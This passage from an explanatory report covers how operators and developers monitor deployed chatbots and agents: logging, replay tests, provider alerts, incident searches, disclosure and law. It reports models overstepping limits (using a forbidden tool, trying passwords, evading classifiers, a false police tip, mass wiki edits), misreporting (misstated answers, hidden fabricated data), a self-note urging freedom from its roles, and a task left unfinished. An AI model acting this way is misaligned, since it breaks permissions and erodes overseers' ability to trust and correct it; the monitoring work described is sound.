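Planted facts reduce errors from both lucky guesses and grading. A developer could give each of 30,000 test accounts a code made of two random words from a list of 1,000, then ask for the code in a session that should have no access to it. A guess would be right at most once in a million tries, and a program that looks for the exact code makes almost no grading errors. If none of the codes came back, the leak rate would be below about one in 10,000 sessions, at least for accounts like these.

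Elicitation probabilities would not help find such leaks. Sampling a prompt 10,000 times shows how the model's answers vary when the context stays the same, but a fault that attaches another user's notes changes the context. The betting test is a better fit. A researcher could create new accounts, give a random half of them a long chat history, turn memory off on every account, send the same opening message from each, and score how familiar each reply sounds. With memory off, the two groups' scores should have the same distribution, so she could set the tolerance to zero and keep adding accounts for as long as she liked.

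## What monitoring can a platform operator reasonably do?

Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs can require millions of conversations and, for some methods, access to the model's internals. Most organisations that run a chatbot have neither. An operator's options depend mainly on who holds the model's weights. A developer that runs its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, controls everything from the training data to the chat interface. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has the weights but knows little about the training. A travel company that sends its customers' messages to Anthropic or OpenAI through a programming interface has only its own software and the answers it receives.

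| Task | Developer running its own model | Operator hosting open weights | Operator using another company's interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the model version | Exact weights and software | Exact weights and software | Only the name the provider gives |
| Record the system prompt and retrieved memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, except anything the provider adds |
| Run fixed test prompts on a schedule | Yes | Yes | Yes, paying for each request |
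| Sample traffic from users who consent | Yes, often in huge volumes | Yes, from its own product | Yes, from its own product |
| Compare versions | Any, including unreleased ones | Any it has kept | Only those the provider still offers |
| Take structured user reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use internal probes | Yes | Yes | No |

The travel company can explain many reports of odd behaviour by checking the instructions and stored notes it can see.

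### Records and routine tests

To investigate a response later, an operator needs a record of:

- the date, the model's name, and settings such as temperature and reasoning;
- the system prompt, or a number that identifies its version;
- every memory or document the software retrieved, as it stood at that moment;
- the model's tool calls and their results.

Retrieved memories are the easiest part to lose, because users edit and delete them. The model's name matters even within one product. Anthropic's safety classifiers, for instance, can pass a request meant for Claude Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8, so a user who complains about Opus 5 may have been talking to Opus 4.8.

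Storing responses and their context is cheap. If each response and its context take up 20 kilobytes, 100,000 responses a day take up two gigabytes. The main drawback is that the operator then holds many private conversations, which somebody could steal or a court could demand.

Scheduled tests need no customer data. An operator could write 300 prompts that resemble its usual traffic, add some pairs of tasks in both orders, and run each prompt ten times a week. At 1,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, that costs about $30 a week. The tests are mainly meant to catch silent changes, such as the shift in a Claude model's answers while its version name stayed the same. When the results move, the operator should rerun the tests with the previous system prompt. If the old results return, the edit to the system prompt caused the change; if they don't, the cause is probably the provider's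 model or another part of the software.

Many organisations have no earlier results to compare with. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. They describe a lack of trusted standards for monitoring. Workshop participants were often unsure what to measure, how to set a baseline, and what to do when a measurement looked wrong. They also said that logs were scattered across systems and that vendors added features faster than customers could check them.

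User reports can reveal behaviours that no test covers. A useful report form records the exact response and what the user expected, and includes a request for permission to open that one conversation. It should not include leading questions such as "Did the chatbot seem to remember you?", which encourage users to answer yes. Reports are a poor measure of how often a behaviour occurs, though. One participant in the NIST workshops expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

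Tester reports and measurements can also disagree. Outside testers of Claude Opus 5 told Anthropic that the model sometimes did less than they had asked, and internal testers complained of a condescending tone. Anthropic's automated audit also found the tone slightly more condescending, but the company says some of the other feedback did not match its measurements. A mismatch doesn't prove the testers were wrong, because the audit may have measured something slightly different.

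### From one complaint to a cause

Suppose a customer tells the travel company that its chatbot asked about her daughter's wheelchair, which she is sure she never mentioned. The company should first copy the full request and response and exempt them from automatic deletion. If it keeps logs for 30 days and she complains after four weeks, it has two days to do this.

With her permission, an employee can then search the context for any mention of the wheelchair. This search will settle many cases. For example, the software may have retrieved a 2024 booking in which she asked the company, rather than the chatbot, for an accessible room.

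If the context contains nothing about a wheelchair, the company can send exactly the same context to the same model version 50 times. If 40 replies mention a wheelchair, something else in the context is prompting them, perhaps a question about step-free hotels. If none do, the true rate for that context is probably below 6%, which makes a lucky guess less likely. The company should then suspect that its record of the context is incomplete or that its software delivered another customer's reply.

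To find the source of a memory-like response, the operator can remove parts of the context one at a time, or send the customer's messages from a clean account. If the source is still unclear, it can plant random facts in test accounts and check whether any appear in later responses.

To estimate how common the problem is, the company could use a program to search replies for names and booking numbers that do not appear in the matching context. This would find leaked identifiers but miss vaguer details, such as a mention of a wheelchair. If the wheelchair turns out to belong to another customer's family, the company should switch off the memory feature before it starts counting cases.

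The same sequence works for a complaint that the chatbot refuses some kind of work, although replay is more informative here because a refusal is easier to reproduce. Imagine that an accountant asks an assistant to match 400 payments to invoices, and it stops partway and tells her to do the rest. The operator replays her request with one change at a time:

| Request | Unfinished answers in 50 runs |
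|---|---|
| Exactly as sent | 35 |
| With a higher limit on answer length | 33 |
| Without the instruction to "keep answers short" | 6 |
| With 40 payments instead of 400 | 2 |

In this invented example, the instruction to be brief causes most of the trouble, and only on long tasks. The length limit makes no clear difference, since the change from 35 to 33 could easily be due to chance. The operator can rewrite the instruction and then check how many similar requests ended early in the past month.

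If removing the instruction had changed nothing, the operator would try an older version of the model and other companies' models. It could also test for a preference by letting the model choose between the matching task and an equally long one, with the options shown in both orders. An operator that hosts an open-weight model could compare the model's activations on the two tasks.

An operator can usually trace a behaviour to a prompt, a memory feature or a version change, but not to a training reward. But it can send the provider saved requests that reproduce the problem, which are far more useful than a complaint that the model has become lazy.

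### What the provider passes on

Operators that use another company's interface depend partly on what the provider chooses to tell them. OpenAI's technical documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in situations such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. If something looks wrong, OpenAI can alert the operator and sometimes stop the conversation.

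Two products that use the same model may get different protection because of how they were built, even if the programmer made that choice for unrelated reasons. OpenAI monitors requests sent through its Responses interface, but it can stop a conversation automatically only if the operator preserves context in certain ways. This monitoring doesn't cover requests sent through the Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks still apply.

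An alert gives the operator only identifiers that it can match with its own records and, sometimes, the category of the concern. The category may be missing when, for example, OpenAI has agreed not to retain the operator's data. OpenAI warns that a flag doesn't establish that the agent did anything wrong, that the system can miss problems, and that the alerts are not a complete history. The review runs alongside the agent, so an alert may arrive after the agent has deleted files. An operator that wants to prevent such actions needs to require human approval beforehand.

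The system looks for agents that misread instructions when the stakes are high. It would not help the accountant or the travel customer, so the operator itself has to look for preferences and apparent memories.

### How much developers catch, and how late

Developers publish few figures from live monitoring, and most of those concern use by their own staff. Anthropic monitored internal traffic from Claude Opus 5 and its unfinished versions, including some test transcripts. It caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). Answers that seriously misrepresented how the model had reached them were also below 0.01%, and attempts to get into a service illegitimately were rarer still. In one case, the model was accidentally logged out during a test and tried common passwords.

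If an agent's session took 200 completions and the cases were spread evenly, about 2% of sessions would contain a case at a rate of 0.01%. The 0.01% rate includes only cases the monitoring caught, and customers may use the model quite differently from Anthropic's engineers.

Some of these cases would be hard for an operator to find if it saved only the final text, because the answers look normal. In one, Opus 5 had clear instructions not to fetch web pages with a command-line tool. It quoted the rule in its written reasoning, argued that the rule did not apply, and used the tool without mentioning this in its answer. In another, the reasoning for a multiple-choice question reached 3,300, which was not one of the options, but the answer presented about 3,600 as the result of the calculation.

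Anthropic examined the first case with a tool that translates a model's activations into words. The readouts referred to a grader, although this was not a training exercise, and described the action as "deceptive" and "dishonest". This suggests that the rule-breaking was more than a misreading, but the readouts are interpretations of the activations and could be wrong. An operator without access to the model's weights could not have made this check.

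Detection can also be slow. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out purchases, logins and "anything destructive", but not submitting forms. The company found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days after that, going by the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam.

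The police called the delay unacceptable. The log may not have shown any sign of failure, since the model had been asked to complete a task on a web page and had completed one. A monitor would have had to recognise that this form went to a real murder investigation. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended action, including reaching data behind a paywall. Anthropic judges that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. The company has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

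Searching old logs thoroughly is a large job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that the company came across in August while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

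Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million, or about 2%, for a Claude model to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but because the search targeted internet access, it could have missed a model that had an odd preference or repeated another user's details.

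### Deciding what to disclose

Outsiders sometimes find incidents that a developer has not disclosed. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the incident and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

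OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. The voluntary framework covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misalignment. The examples given in AsiaOne's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) are new ways for models to act without authorisation or coordinate with one another.

OpenAI also released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In one, a model wrote files and tried to put them on the internet so that it could cite them as sources. In another, a model made up data it could not find and at first tried to hide this. *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its AI* (Kitson, 2026) also describes instructions that OpenAI's software had left for itself, recommending that it be freed from the roles that "bind other chatbots"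 and treat the user as an equal.

A note like this, supplied to a later session, could make a chatbot seem to keep a personality between conversations. OpenAI said it saw no change in behaviour afterwards but still disclosed the case, so a behaviour need not cause harm to qualify for disclosure. The six reports in six months are a selection, so they don't show how often these behaviours occur.

### Should operators read more conversations?

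Reading more transcripts would find more problems, and software has made this affordable. Anthropic reported in 2024 that its clustering tool cost $49 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, summarising 481 million transcripts would cost about $236,000. The real figure would probably be higher, because transcripts of agents at work can be far longer than chats. But a human reviewer spending five minutes on each transcript would need more than 400 working years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic's software passed on.

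Operators therefore use models to screen most of the transcripts, and the models make mistakes. Operators can estimate how many by adding a few transcripts known to show the behaviour, to count misses, and some ordinary ones, to count false alarms.

Users also have a strong interest in not being watched. They tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and money, often because no person is listening. Removing names only partly protects them, because a time and a few details can identify someone. Privacy law and contracts add further limits. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that companies may be unable to share activity logs without consent, and that promises to business customers may prevent sharing altogether. Developers often exclude business traffic from their studies for these reasons, so an operator may be the only one able to see what a model does in its product.

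Asking users to consent to monitoring protects them but can bias the results. If 60% of users agree and a behaviour occurs in 0.5% of their conversations, the measured rate will be 0.5%. If it occurs in 2% of other users' conversations, the true rate across all users is 1.1%, more than twice as high. This bias could easily affect measurements of the drift in character that Lu and colleagues found in emotional conversations, since people who confide in a chatbot may be the least willing to let anyone read what they wrote.

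One compromise is to have software look for users' reactions. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using a reasoning model to find conversations in which users respond as though the model had not helped them, even if they haven't noticed a specific fault. OpenAI analyses past conversations only where users' settings allow it. The method is better suited to detecting refusals, which tend to annoy people, than flattery or a persona that seems to remember its user, which many people enjoy.

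How much of users' conversations an operator reads should depend on what it is looking for. Software that scans for attempts to break into other systems can prevent serious harm to people outside the conversation, which is a good reason to scan widely. Harmless habits, such as frequent mentions of goblins, don't justify this. Scheduled tests, word counts that keep no text, and conversations that users volunteer should be enough to detect them. An operator may then take longer to notice a rare quirk, but the delay does little harm.

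The same principle can apply to how long a company keeps its logs. With a 30-day limit on its test logs, Anthropic would have deleted the record of the false police tip six weeks before it looked. Test logs contain little or no customer data, so a company can keep them for years. It can delete customers' conversations after a few weeks, keeping only counts and any conversations that somebody has reported.

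### What the law asks

The main American laws on advanced AI concern catastrophes and place duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

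California's list of incidents includes a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to evade controls or monitoring. This is the closest match to the behaviours discussed here, but it counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Opus 5's use of a forbidden tool to fetch a web page would be very unlikely to qualify.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor might check whether a developer's monitoring works, which could indirectly improve the detection of harmless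 behaviour too.

The EU AI Act goes further and requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines and post-release monitoring for signatories. Anthropic has a single compliance framework for this code and California's law.

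The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to monitor them once they are on the market. Organisations that use these systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Mondaq points out that the monitoring duty is binding even though NIST found that nobody has validated methods for it. A company could therefore formally comply by using a monitoring system that detects very little.

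None of these laws would require anyone to report a harmless preference, such as a chatbot's preference for inventing a language over sorting a list. A preference could matter legally if it affected people's rights, for instance if a recruitment assistant favoured applicants of one nationality, but the legal problem would then be the discrimination.

Apparent memory is different because it may involve personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that discloses one customer's details to another has probably had a data breach. It must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It would not be this kind of breach if the chatbot guessed the detail from the customer's own messages or properly retrieved it from her own account. She could also ask the company for a copy of the personal data it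 holds about her, including saved memories. If the company did not keep the context behind the reply about the wheelchair, it may be unable to tell whether it had a breach to report.
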